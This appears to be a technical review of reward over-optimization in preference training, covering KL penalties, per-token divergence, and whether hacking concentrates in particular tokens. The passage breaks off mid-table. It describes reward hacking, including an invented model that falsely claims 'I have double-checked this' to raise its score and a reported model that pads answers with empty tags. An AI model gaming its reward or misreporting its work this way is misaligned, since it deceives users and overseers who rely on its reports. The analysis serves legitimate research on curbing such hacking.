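# Where over-optimization concentrates within a response, and penalties that vary by token

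## Preference training, its penalty, and what "localized" can mean

Preference training comes after a language model has learned to predict text. People, or other models standing in for them, compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers derive a score, called the proxy reward, from the comparisons. Because the comparisons are limited and noisy, this score only approximates an answer's true quality, meaning how well it gives people what they want. A model can learn to raise the proxy reward without improving its answers, which is called reward hacking or exploitation. Over-optimization is training past the point where raising the proxy reward still raises true quality. Researchers have asked whether exploitation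 is concentrated in particular parts of a response, such as an opening phrase or the final answer, and whether a constraint that is stronger in some parts than in others would reduce it.

### Tokens and scores

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens generated so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. Software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. If h_t is the prompt plus all the response tokens before position t, the probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities π(y_t | h_t) of its tokens.

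Token entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token at one position. It is the negative of the sum, over the vocabulary, of each token's probability times the logarithm of that probability. Entropy is close to zero when the next token is nearly certain, as in the second half of a long name. When the probability is split equally among eight tokens, entropy is log 8, or about 2.1 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

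The proxy reward usually comes from a second model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the standard recipe, which adds a small layer to a language model to turn its internal state at the last token into a single number r(x, y), then fits that number to the annotators' choices. The fit assumes that people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is the logistic function, so a score gap of 2 means an 88% chance that they prefer A. Training minimizes −log σ of the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss. The annotators mark whole responses and the reward model returns one number for each, so the procedure doesn't record which words contributed to the score.

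For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program, an approach called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests as the usual sources of the reward. Like a reward model, these programs normally return one number per response.

### The objective, and what it charges per token

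Maximizing the proxy reward alone would let the model go wherever the score leads. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the one training started from:

J(π) = E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

The expectation is over prompts and over responses that the trained model writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over those responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows when the trained model often writes responses that are improbable under the reference model. The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward needed to offset one nat of divergence. The exact maximizer multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then normalizes. If one response scores 0.2 higher than another, its probability relative to the other increases by a factor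 of about 7.4 when β = 0.1 and about 1.2 when β = 1.

Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the log-ratio inside the KL splits into one term for each position. Take the term at position t, hold the preceding text h_t fixed, and average over the next token alone. What comes out is the KL between the two next-token distributions at that position, the per-token KL. Averaging over everything the trained model might have written before gives the chain rule:

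KL(whole response) = E( KL_1 + KL_2 + … + KL_T )

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to show that treating the whole response as one action is equivalent to treating each token as a separate action. In the token-level version, the penalty applies at every step, while the reward model's score arrives only at the end marker.

The ordinary penalty is uniform in that the same β multiplies every KL_t, so a nat of divergence on the greeting is penalized exactly as much as a nat on a digit of the final answer. The policy can still change more at some tokens than at others, because the reward at stake differs from one token to the next. A token-dependent penalty replaces β with a β_t inside the sum.

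A limit on a response's total KL can keep a rare hack rare only if the limit is small. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses a checker that accepts or rejects responses and sometimes errs. If training starts at the reference model and never lowers the objective, as in idealized gradient ascent, the KL cannot exceed (1 − p)/β, where p is the share of responses the checker accepted at the start. With p = 0.4 and β = 0.05, the bound is 12 nats for the whole response. Making a phrase certain adds only −log q nats to the KL if the reference model wrote it with probability q, so 12 nats is enough to make a phrase universal even if the reference model wrote it only once in 160,000 responses. The paper adds that the penalty does not depend on which of the accepted answers are correct.

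### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Two of the common training algorithms are online: the current model writes responses, something scores them, and an update follows. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) computes for each token the ratio ρ_t of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that wrote the batch. It also estimates an advantage A_t, meaning how much better things went after this token than expected, with the help of an extra network that predicts the reward to come from each position. PPO then maximizes the average over tokens of

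min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

Clipping sets a token's gradient to zero for that batch if its advantage is positive and its probability has already risen by more than a factor of 1 + ε, or if its advantage is negative and its probability has fallen below 1 − ε times its earlier value. Otherwise, the update is unchanged. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, gives limits of 0.2 downward and 0.28 upward for its reasoning stage. Clipping limits change relative to a recent version of the model, so many small permitted updates can still move the model far from where it began.

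Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops PPO's extra network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and sets each response's advantage to its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response out of four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, every token in the right response gets an advantage of about 1.7, including the tokens in a greeting. Lambert notes that PPO subtracts each per-token KL from that token's reward before computing advantages, while GRPO usually adds the KL to the loss as a separate term.

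Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and needs no separate reward model. By the formula for the exact maximizer, if the model were optimal, the reward of a response would equal β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant that cancels within a pair. DPO substitutes this expression into the preference formula to get a loss that falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, more than that of the rejected one. Each log-ratio is again a sum over tokens, multiplied by a single β.

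### Over-optimization, measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the experiments that shaped how people think about over-optimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to track true quality during training, but human labels were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers held back a tenth of these for validation and trained proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

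The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and the constants a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers fitted it on data up to n = 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data both helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

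The gold model in this design stands in for people, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, the design can't measure any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It reports that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The useful KL budget therefore grows only logarithmically with the data. In the paper's theoretical model, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

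In 2022, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would. At a given distance, it came with a higher proxy score but no better gold score. They warned that this could be sensitive to hyperparameters, and the point is not settled. Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimization at a given KL distance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that lowering β over successive rounds beat a fixed β, and that periodically replacing the reference model with the current one did better still. So how a penalty is applied seems to matter, at least in some set-ups.

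All these curves use the KL of whole responses. Gao and colleagues noted that some changes raise KL without affecting either reward, while "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could change behaviour a great deal within a small KL budget. The total KL alone does not distinguish these cases.

### What developers do with the penalty now

According to Lambert, most RLHF runs with a learned reward model still used a KL penalty as of 2026. In reasoning training, many teams removed the penalty to let the model explore, because runs had become longer and checkable rewards had proved harder to over-optimize. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes how the first RLHF work on language models continuously adjusted the penalty coefficient β to hit a target KL. Later practice settled on a small constant, such as 0.05 in the open-instruct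 codebase, or on zero. GLM-5 dropped the penalty, and the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no reference model at all. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses milder but lowered the reward, and the final version uses β = 0.

With β = 0 the objective no longer mentions the base model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, and nothing in it discourages forgetting. Some teams have found that they needed the term after all:

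- *ReToolSQL* (2026), on models that write database queries, describes a run without a penalty in which entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy then levelled off early. Starting at β = 0.005 and stepping down to zero by step 80 avoided this.
- In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it.
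- *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) used 0.1 for almost all its applications.

These values are hard to compare because β has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward. The failures in the first two are also failures of stability and exploration, which can occur without reward hacking. Runs with β = 0 rely mostly on clipping and similar methods, which limit drift from the model that generated the data. A comparison between uniform and token-dependent KL penalties doesn't cover these runs, where the relevant question is whether clipping should vary by token.

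### Three things "localized" can mean

Suppose a user writes that a recipe for four people takes 300 g of flour and asks how much ten people need. The right answer is 750 g. After training, a model replies: "Sure, happy to help! Ten people is two and a half times four, so multiply 300 by 2.5. I have double-checked this. Answer: 725 g." The example is invented, and so are the facts that go with it:

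| Part of the response | Did the model change here? | Is the reward model wrong here? | Did reward rise here without quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening: "Sure, happy to help!" | Yes: from 1% of responses to 95% | No: it adds nothing to the score | No |
| Body: "I have double-checked this." | Yes: from 2% to 90% | Yes: it adds 0.8, check or no check | Yes |
| Final answer: "725 g" | No: the slip is as common as before | Yes: 725 g and 750 g score the same | No |

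In its first sense, "localized" refers to where the model changed. Per-token KL measures this directly by comparing the trained and reference models on the same text. Here the opening greeting changed most, at about 4.2 nats, compared with 3.2 for the double-checking sentence. This change is harmless, and it might have spread only because the greeting happened to occur in responses that won for other reasons, since GRPO gives every token in a winning response the same credit. Tightening the penalty wherever KL is highest would suppress the greeting.

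A reward model can also score one part of a response correctly and another incorrectly. Researchers locate these errors by editing or masking parts of a response and measuring how the score changes, which requires no training run. In the example, this would reveal two errors, one in how the reward model scores the body and one in how it scores the final answer. Only the first has made the model's responses worse so far, but training might exploit the second if a penalty kept it from exploiting the first.

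Showing that a model exploits the proxy reward in a particular span requires measuring both the proxy reward and true quality, the latter by correct answers, human judgement or a gold model. One test is to restore the old wording in that span of the trained model's response and compare both scores with those of the new wording. If the new wording raised the proxy reward without improving true quality, the model exploited the reward in that span. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning* reports a model that sometimes left the section meant for its observations empty and went straight to the answer. When a reward for length was added, the model padded some responses with extra formatting tags that contained no thinking, which makes the offending tokens easy to identify.

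The tokens where training changes the model often differ from the tokens that affect the reward, and they can differ even within a single hack. In "I have double-checked this", the trained model departs from the reference model at "I", where the sentence begins. Once the sentence is under way, both models may find "checked" almost certain, so the per-token KL there is close to zero, yet "checked" may be the word the reward model responds to. Accurate maps of KL and of reward errors can therefore highlight different words in this sentence.

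Benchmark comparisons give only indirect evidence about where over-optimization concentrates within a response. If a method scores higher when it varies the penalty by token, the variation was useful, but it could have helped by preserving exploration or stabilizing the updates rather than by reducing reward exploitation.

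## Mathematical arguments that a uniform penalty produces uneven change

The policy that best balances reward against a uniform penalty changes some tokens far more than others, and a short derivation shows which ones. Researchers have also offered rougher arguments about the final answer, the decision to stop or retry, and the opening words. Several of these arguments hold only under narrow conditions.

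### The best policy, one token at a time

Start with the last token. Suppose the text so far, h, needs one more token, and ending it with token a earns the final reward Q(h, a). The model has to choose probabilities π(a) that maximize

Σ_a π(a) [ Q(h, a) − β log( π(a) / π_ref(a | h) ) ]

Now define two quantities:

V(h) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | h) exp( Q(h, a) / β )

π*(a | h) = π_ref(a | h) exp( (Q(h, a) − V(h)) / β )

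The V(h) in the exponent makes the probabilities π* add up to one. Substituting both definitions into the objective gives V(h) − β KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π = π* maximizes the objective, and the maximum value is V(h).

One position earlier, choosing token a produces the text h + a, from which the model can achieve at most V(h + a). Setting Q(h, a) = V(h + a) gives the same problem with the same solution, and the argument repeats back to the prompt. Q, the soft value of a token, is the expected final reward after that token minus the expected penalty on all later tokens, if the model continues optimally. So at every position, the optimal probability of a token is proportional to its reference probability times exp(Q/β).

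This agrees with the whole-response formula. Multiplying the token probabilities cancels each Q against the next position's V and leaves the reference probability of the response times exp((r − V(x))/β), where V(x) is the value at the prompt.

The same algebra works with a token-dependent coefficient, as long as β_t depends only on the text so far. Each position then has its own factor exp(Q/β_t), so doubling β_t replaces the factor with its square root. But the cancellation no longer works, so two responses with equal rewards and equal reference probabilities can end up with different probabilities, depending on where in the text the choice of token affected the reward. A token-dependent penalty therefore changes both the optimal policy and how training reaches it.

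### Where per-token KL is large

At the optimum, the per-token KL is the average of (Q − V)/β over the tokens the trained model picks. When the values differ by much less than β, this is approximately

KL_t ≈ Var(Q) / (2β²)

where the variance is over next tokens, weighted by their reference probabilities. If every plausible next token has the same value, the variance is zero and the model has no reason to change there.

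With β = 0.1 and two candidate tokens whose values differ by 0.1, the size of the change depends on their reference probabilities. If the reference model gives each token a probability of 50%, the optimum raises the better one to 73%, at a KL of 0.11 nats. If the better token starts at 0.1%, the optimum raises it only to 0.27%, at a KL of 0.001 nats. A rare token can still change a lot if the gap in value is large enough. With a gap of 1 instead of 0.1, the optimum raises the same token from 0.1% to about 96%, at a KL of 6.4 nats. Whether a token counts as "plausible" therefore depends on the gap divided by β as well as on its reference probability.

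Change can be uneven even when the reward has no errors. A model trained on a perfect reward would also change most at the tokens that decide success, such as a minus sign in a calculation. An error in the reward also does not necessarily cause change. In the recipe example, 725 g and 750 g score the same, so the optimal policy does not change their relative probabilities.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a closely related result for safety training. Training minimizes λ times expected harm plus the KL from a base model, so λ corresponds to 1/β. Each new token raises or lowers the expected harm of the finished response, and Young calls the average squared change at a position its harm information. Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so harm information summed over all positions equals the variance of harm. For instance, suppose half of a model's responses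 to a request are harmful, which gives a variance of 0.25. Half of the responses open with "Sure", and 90% of those are harmful. The rest open with "Sorry", and 10% of those are harmful. The first token then has harm information of 0.16, or 64% of the total, and later tokens account for the remaining 0.09.

Young then proves that the gradient of expected harm at a position is the covariance between the expected harm that each candidate token leads to and the score function, which is the gradient of that token's log-probability. If all candidates lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. So if the first k tokens determine whether a response is harmful, later positions contribute nothing to the gradient. For small λ, the per-token KL at the optimum is at most of order λ² times the harm information, which matches the variance formula above.

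The result about KL assumes an exponential family of distributions, and its proof solves a separate equation for each position, as if each had its own parameters. Real networks use the same weights at every position, so training on the first token can also change predictions for the tenth. The result also gives only an upper bound, so KL must be small where there is little harm information, but it can also be small where there is a lot.

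This limits what token-dependent penalties can achieve. Where the reward provides no training signal, the model stays near the reference whatever the value of β_t, so lowering β_t there will not produce useful change. Young's remedy keeps the KL weight unchanged and adds a term that trains the model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, which creates a training signal at late positions.

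### The cost of two routes

Suppose training rewards a model for agreeing with the most common answer among its own samples, and that answer is usually "1". The model could write "1" at the end regardless of its working. It could also change its working at thirty points to reach the common answer more often. Assume for now that both routes raise the proxy reward by the same amount.

Moving one token from reference probability q to p costs at least

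p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

nats, with equality when the other tokens keep their relative proportions.

| Change | Cost in nats | Cost if the answer token's weight doubles |
|---|---|---|
| One answer token, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.76 | 3.52 |
| Thirty reasoning tokens, from 0.5 to 0.7 each | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| One answer token, from 0.01 to 0.99 | 4.50 | 9.01 |

With β = 0.1, a uniform penalty reduces the reward by 0.18 for changing the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and by 0.25 for changing the reasoning. Doubling the weight on the answer token makes the penalty for changing the answer the larger of the two, as does any weight above 1.4.

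Which route incurs the smaller penalty depends heavily on the numbers, and it is not always the one that changes fewer tokens. If 21 reasoning tokens were enough instead of thirty, the reasoning route would already have the lower total under the uniform penalty. And if the working strongly supports another answer, the probability of "1" may start at 0.01 rather than 0.1. Raising it to 0.99 then incurs a penalty of 4.50 nats on a single token, nearly twice the total for all thirty changes to the reasoning.

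Reversing the order helps only if the other route improves quality. The penalty is the same whether the thirty changes improve the arithmetic or produce working that argues for "1" in every problem.

The table leaves out another route, in which the model writes "so the answer must be 1" just before the answer. As with "I have double-checked this", most of the KL then falls at the start of that sentence, in text that carries the ordinary weight. Doubling the weight on the answer token adds almost nothing to the penalty, because a penalty on a span only covers decisions that the model makes inside that span.

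### Arguments that count tokens

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, argue that change should concentrate on the final answer when the reward comes from majority voting. Their Lemma 4 uses the form of KL penalty common in GRPO, which adds r − log r − 1 for each sampled token, where r is the token's reference probability divided by its current probability. This term is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise, so changing many reasoning tokens adds more positive terms to the penalty than changing the few answer tokens. Since the reward depends only on the answer, Ye and colleagues conclude that training favours changing the answer.

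The proof counts positions but doesn't measure the penalty at each one, which can be large, as the 4.50-nat answer token shows. The penalty is also disproportionately small for small changes. Raising one token's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.19 nats, while raising thirty tokens from 0.5 to 0.51 adds 0.006 nats in total, for the same combined increase in probability. If many tokens each contributed a little to the reward, the same penalty would favour spreading the change out. Lemma 4's conclusion therefore requires a short answer span, an answer that influences the reward much more than any reasoning token does, and a winning answer that already has a reasonable probability.

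Majority voting can satisfy both conditions, and in Ye and colleagues' training runs KL rose much faster on answer tokens than on reasoning tokens. Their wider theorem, that the model ends up giving the same answer to every question, also assumes that the answer is a single choice governed partly by a bias that all inputs share, and that β is small enough not to dominate the reward. The step showing that a collapsed model stops updating uses only the reward gradient, but in a nearly collapsed model the KL term would still pull towards the reference.

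The paper's remedy is to mask the answer span, which removes both the reward gradient and the KL penalty there, rather than to penalize the answer more heavily. Lemma 7, a mirror-image argument, is meant to show that the exploitation won't move into the reasoning. If a constant fraction of the reasoning tokens must change, and each change adds at least a fixed amount to the penalty, the total penalty grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning. This argument covers a model that rewrites its whole chain of reasoning, but not one that inserts "so the answer must be 1", because the penalty for one sentence need not grow with the length of the text around it. Ye and colleagues conclude that the only viable path left is better reasoning, but the lemmas establish only that the reward now acts through the reasoning tokens.

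Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, also count terms in the KL penalty, but compare different parts of the response. They describe a model that attempts a problem, then decides whether to stop or try again. An attempt of L tokens contributes L terms to the penalty, whereas a decision, which they treat as one token, contributes one. For typical attempts of 100 to 500 tokens, the penalty on the attempt is a few hundred times larger. The reward, by contrast, multiplies the gradients of attempts and decisions by the same advantage. Zhao and colleagues infer that the penalty restricts changes in how a model writes solutions but barely restricts changes in its decisions.

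The ratio of L to one assumes that every token diverges from the reference by about the same amount. But the optimal policy diverges where values differ, and in a long attempt they may differ at only a handful of tokens. Changing a single decisive minus sign inside the attempt incurs as much penalty as changing a single decision token. The analysis also assumes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and it leaves out clipping, although the authors argue that the asymmetry would remain with clipping. It also simplifies by treating a decision as one token, whereas the experiments identify decisions by phrases such as "Let me recompute", which are several tokens long.

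Their appendix qualifies the claim that decisions incur little penalty. A decision to stop incurs only its own penalty, but a decision to try again also incurs the expected penalty on the next attempt. If that attempt has 300 tokens and drifts by an average of 0.01 nats per token, trying again adds 3 nats, or a penalty of 0.15 units of reward at β = 0.05. It then has to raise the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points to be worthwhile. A uniform penalty can therefore push a model towards stopping early, even though changing the stop token itself incurs little penalty.

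Zhao and colleagues tested the wider hypothesis on multiplication. On problems with three-digit and nine-digit factors, a model trained by reinforcement learning got 34% right, against 0% for one trained to imitate worked examples that included corrections. On hard problems, the reinforcement learning model kept rejecting roughly 40% to 60% of its wrong answers, while the imitation model almost stopped rejecting them. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning improves decisions, but it is weak evidence about the penalty because the models differ in their whole training method, not just the KL term.

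Equalizing the totals would also be a bad way to set a token-dependent penalty. With a weight 300 times larger, β = 0.05 becomes 15 on the decision token. Even if the right decision earned one more unit of reward than the wrong one, the optimal policy would raise the probability of the right decision only from 50% to 51.7%.

### Why the first tokens might change most

Safety training produces most of its measured change at the start of the response, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Young explains that the first tokens usually determine whether the response is harmful. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, based on how predictable the later tokens are.

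Once a response has begun "Sorry, I cannot", the base model can already complete the refusal. Lyu and colleagues assume that after some position the base model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, for a small ε. Changing the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, barely changes a distribution that is nearly certain. They prove that the gradient of the next-token probabilities at these late positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how fast the logits change with the network's parameters. They argue that early positions therefore supply most of the gradient in both DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses.

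Another theorem extends this from the first update to many. It assumes that gradients and second derivatives are bounded, and it limits the learning rate so that the total distance the parameters move stays below a fixed bound, regardless of the number of steps. The result depends heavily on this last condition, because any smooth model changes little if its parameters move little.

The assumption about near-certainty is strong too. On 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response, Lyu and colleagues found that two Llama models became much more confident after the first few tokens, but only to probabilities of around 0.5. They describe this as a soft version of the assumption, since many wordings can carry the same meaning. But the bound is uninformative at such probabilities. The norm of the relevant derivative of the softmax, the function that turns logits into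 probabilities, cannot exceed 0.5, so a limit of √(2ε) is informative only when ε is below 0.125.

A rough count supports the same point. When training raises the log-probability of a token that has probability p, the push on that token's logit is 1 − p. These pushes add up to 4.75 for five opening tokens with a probability of 0.05, and to 25 for fifty later tokens with an average probability of 0.5. Some of them will cancel inside the network, so the count doesn't prove that late positions contribute more to the overall change. But the measured level of predictability isn't enough to show that early positions do.

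The result also covers only imitation and DPO, not uniform KL penalties in general, and it involves no reward model that could be wrong in one place and right in another. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) suggests another cause, that early tokens get stronger gradients because their dependency chains are shorter and they influence every later prediction.

These explanations predict different results when the important decision comes late. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before a decision token that controls the rest of the response. Its divergence from an unaligned version builds up during the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. This fits Young's explanation, in which change depends on where the decision falls, better than one based on position alone. The evidence comes from only one model, built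 to make its decision at that point, but it is a reason to doubt penalties that depend only on a token's position in the response.

### One reward shared by many tokens

Most of these arguments concern where change should end up. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider how updates get there when a single reward arrives at the end of the response. They assume a discount factor near 1, so the reward counts almost fully at every earlier token, and a weak value baseline, so the predictions PPO subtracts from the reward are small compared with it. Most tokens in a response then have advantages of the same sign, and an update raises or lowers their probabilities together. Chen and colleagues say that a small subset of tokens that disproportionately influence the reward model can dominate such updates, which increases the risk of reward hacking.

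Equal credit leads to unequal change because updates average over many responses. Suppose four responses have an advantage of +1 and four have −1. A greeting that appears in all eight gets pushes that cancel out. "I have double-checked this", which appears only in the four responses with +1, gets a total of +4. A harmless phrase that happens to appear in three responses with +1 and one with −1 gets +2.

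This is a remark rather than a theorem, and Chen and colleagues don't derive which tokens will dominate or by how much. The assumption about the baseline also becomes less plausible as PPO's value network improves. When the network's predictions are accurate, a token's advantage is close to the change in expected reward that the token causes, so tokens that don't change the expected reward get an advantage near zero. The claim about signs holds for GRPO without this assumption, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

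Their remedy divides the reward among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. In its exact form, this preserves the total reward of every response, so it changes how training approaches the optimal policy but not the policy itself. A token-dependent KL penalty does change the optimal policy. In practice, Chen and colleagues rescale each token's advantage instead of assigning separate rewards, which may affect the result of training as well as its path. Late in training, their method reduced the average step-to-step change in the objective from 0.0111 to 0.0072, but the policy drifted further from the reference model, with average KL rising from 0.0052 to 0.0084. They also acknowledge that dividing up a reward can't correct it. If the reward model overrates a bad response, the method passes that error on to the tokens.

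### Two failures that reweighting does not fix

The total KL penalty on a response is sometimes too small for its distribution across tokens to matter much.

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) consider a reference model that predicts what a trusted person would do. A good predictor has to allow for behaviour it has never seen, especially in new situations. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that, after some unprecedented event, the person would start behaving in a particular simple way. Nothing before the event can count against this hypothesis, since it predicts ordinary behaviour until then. If a trained model adopts the new behaviour after the event, its total penalty for the rest of the text is at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the text is. Cohen and colleagues use algorithmic information theory to show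 that simple behaviours get enough probability for this to be a problem, and that maximizing the reward may be one of them. They said that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the failure exactly, but found signs that it was relevant when they fine-tuned a language model.

Here too, most of the penalty falls on the first tokens of the new behaviour. A heavier penalty on the final answer would miss the behaviour completely if it began earlier. A heavier penalty wherever KL is high would catch it, but would also penalise every useful change that is equally surprising. Cohen and colleagues instead propose replacing the reference with a cautious model that withholds probability from actions the trusted person might not take and asks for help when unsure.

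Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a tiny KL divergence from the reference model and no more true quality than that model. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve.

Suppose a response from the reference model scores above r with probability r⁻³, so that scores above a million have probability 10⁻¹⁸. A trained model that produces such responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has an average score of at least about 1,000. Its KL for the whole response is only 0.034 nats. If the probability of exceeding r were e⁻ʳ instead, producing scores above a million equally often would require a KL of about 1,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are light-tailed, like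 these, and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

Token-dependent weights don't fix the heavy-tailed case. The weighted penalty can never exceed the largest weight times the ordinary KL, so even a tenfold weight on every token would raise the penalty in this example only to the equivalent of 0.34 nats. Capping the reward or forbidding the offending outputs would work. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, so heavy tails may not be the usual cause of over-optimization today. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 cannot fail in this way, because its errors cannot exceed 1.

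## Comparisons of models before and after training: which tokens change

If training changes a model mainly at the tokens that determine the reward, comparing the old and new models on the same text should show it. Most of the recent comparisons use models trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and others use safety-trained models.

### Measuring change at one position

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Sparse but Critical*. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model, with two versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. One used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and a looser upper clipping limit. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter constraints. Each trained model made 32 attempts at every problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. The researchers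 then compared the trained model's next-token distribution with the base model's at each position in those answers.

Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. If p and q are the two next-token distributions and m is their average, then

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between the two models' next-token distributions is zero when the models agree and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. Per-token KL has no upper limit, so a few extreme positions can dominate its average. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% before training and one of them rises to 90% afterwards, the JS divergence is about 0.10. Meng and colleagues call a divergence high when it is above that level.

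Meng and colleagues also truncated both distributions, as their sampling procedure did, by keeping only the most probable tokens that together reach 70% of the probability. Truncation can hide real changes. For example, if training raises a token's probability from 72% to 99%, both truncated distributions contain only that token and the JS divergence is zero, although the per-token KL is 0.28 nats. When they repeated the measurement without truncation, the great majority of positions still showed almost no change.

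### Reinforcement learning changes few positions

Divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. A KL penalty cannot explain the low divergence under DAPO, which does not use one. At many positions, the base model was already nearly certain of the next token, so its prediction had little room to change. At others, the choice of token may not have affected the reward. The difference between the two recipes is harder to interpret because DAPO also improved accuracy more. The DAPO model answered 44.8% of the AIME 2024 problems correctly, compared with 25.5% for the SimpleRL model and 8.2% for the base model.

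Average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to choosing an approach, and the later rise to formatting the answer and ending the response. They found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. But individual responses varied widely, with large changes scattered throughout, so a penalty based only on position would fit the average pattern much better than it would fit most individual responses.

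Divergence depended on a word's role in its context, so the token alone is not a reliable guide either. "The" was among the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, yet most of its occurrences had low divergence.

Even where the distributions differed most, training mainly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Under DAPO, that token had a probability below 1% in the base model in only about 5% of cases. Meng and colleagues caution that these rare cases may still matter for reasoning.

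Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on 42,000 worked solutions changed many more positions, and changed them by more. Divergence was elevated throughout the response, though still highest near the start. Fine-tuning therefore does not always produce sparse changes, but the early peak appears even without a reward. The solutions came from a different model, so some of the additional change may reflect a new writing style.

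Meng and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model through DAPO training and measured every checkpoint on text that the final model had written. The largest divergences grew fastest. The set of changed positions became more similar to the final set gradually, then sharply near the end. A developer who used an early checkpoint to choose which positions to penalize more heavily would miss many of those that eventually changed most.

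### Swapping tokens between the two models

To test whether the changed tokens matter, Meng and colleagues generated answers using tokens from both models. In the forward version, the base model writes the answer, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the JS divergence between the models exceeds a threshold (0.03 for SimpleRL on AIME 2024). After a set number of these interventions, the base model finishes alone. In the reverse version, the trained model writes the answer and the base model supplies the inserted tokens.

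| Recipe and test | Trained model's tokens in base answers | Accuracy | Base tokens in trained model's answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.86%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
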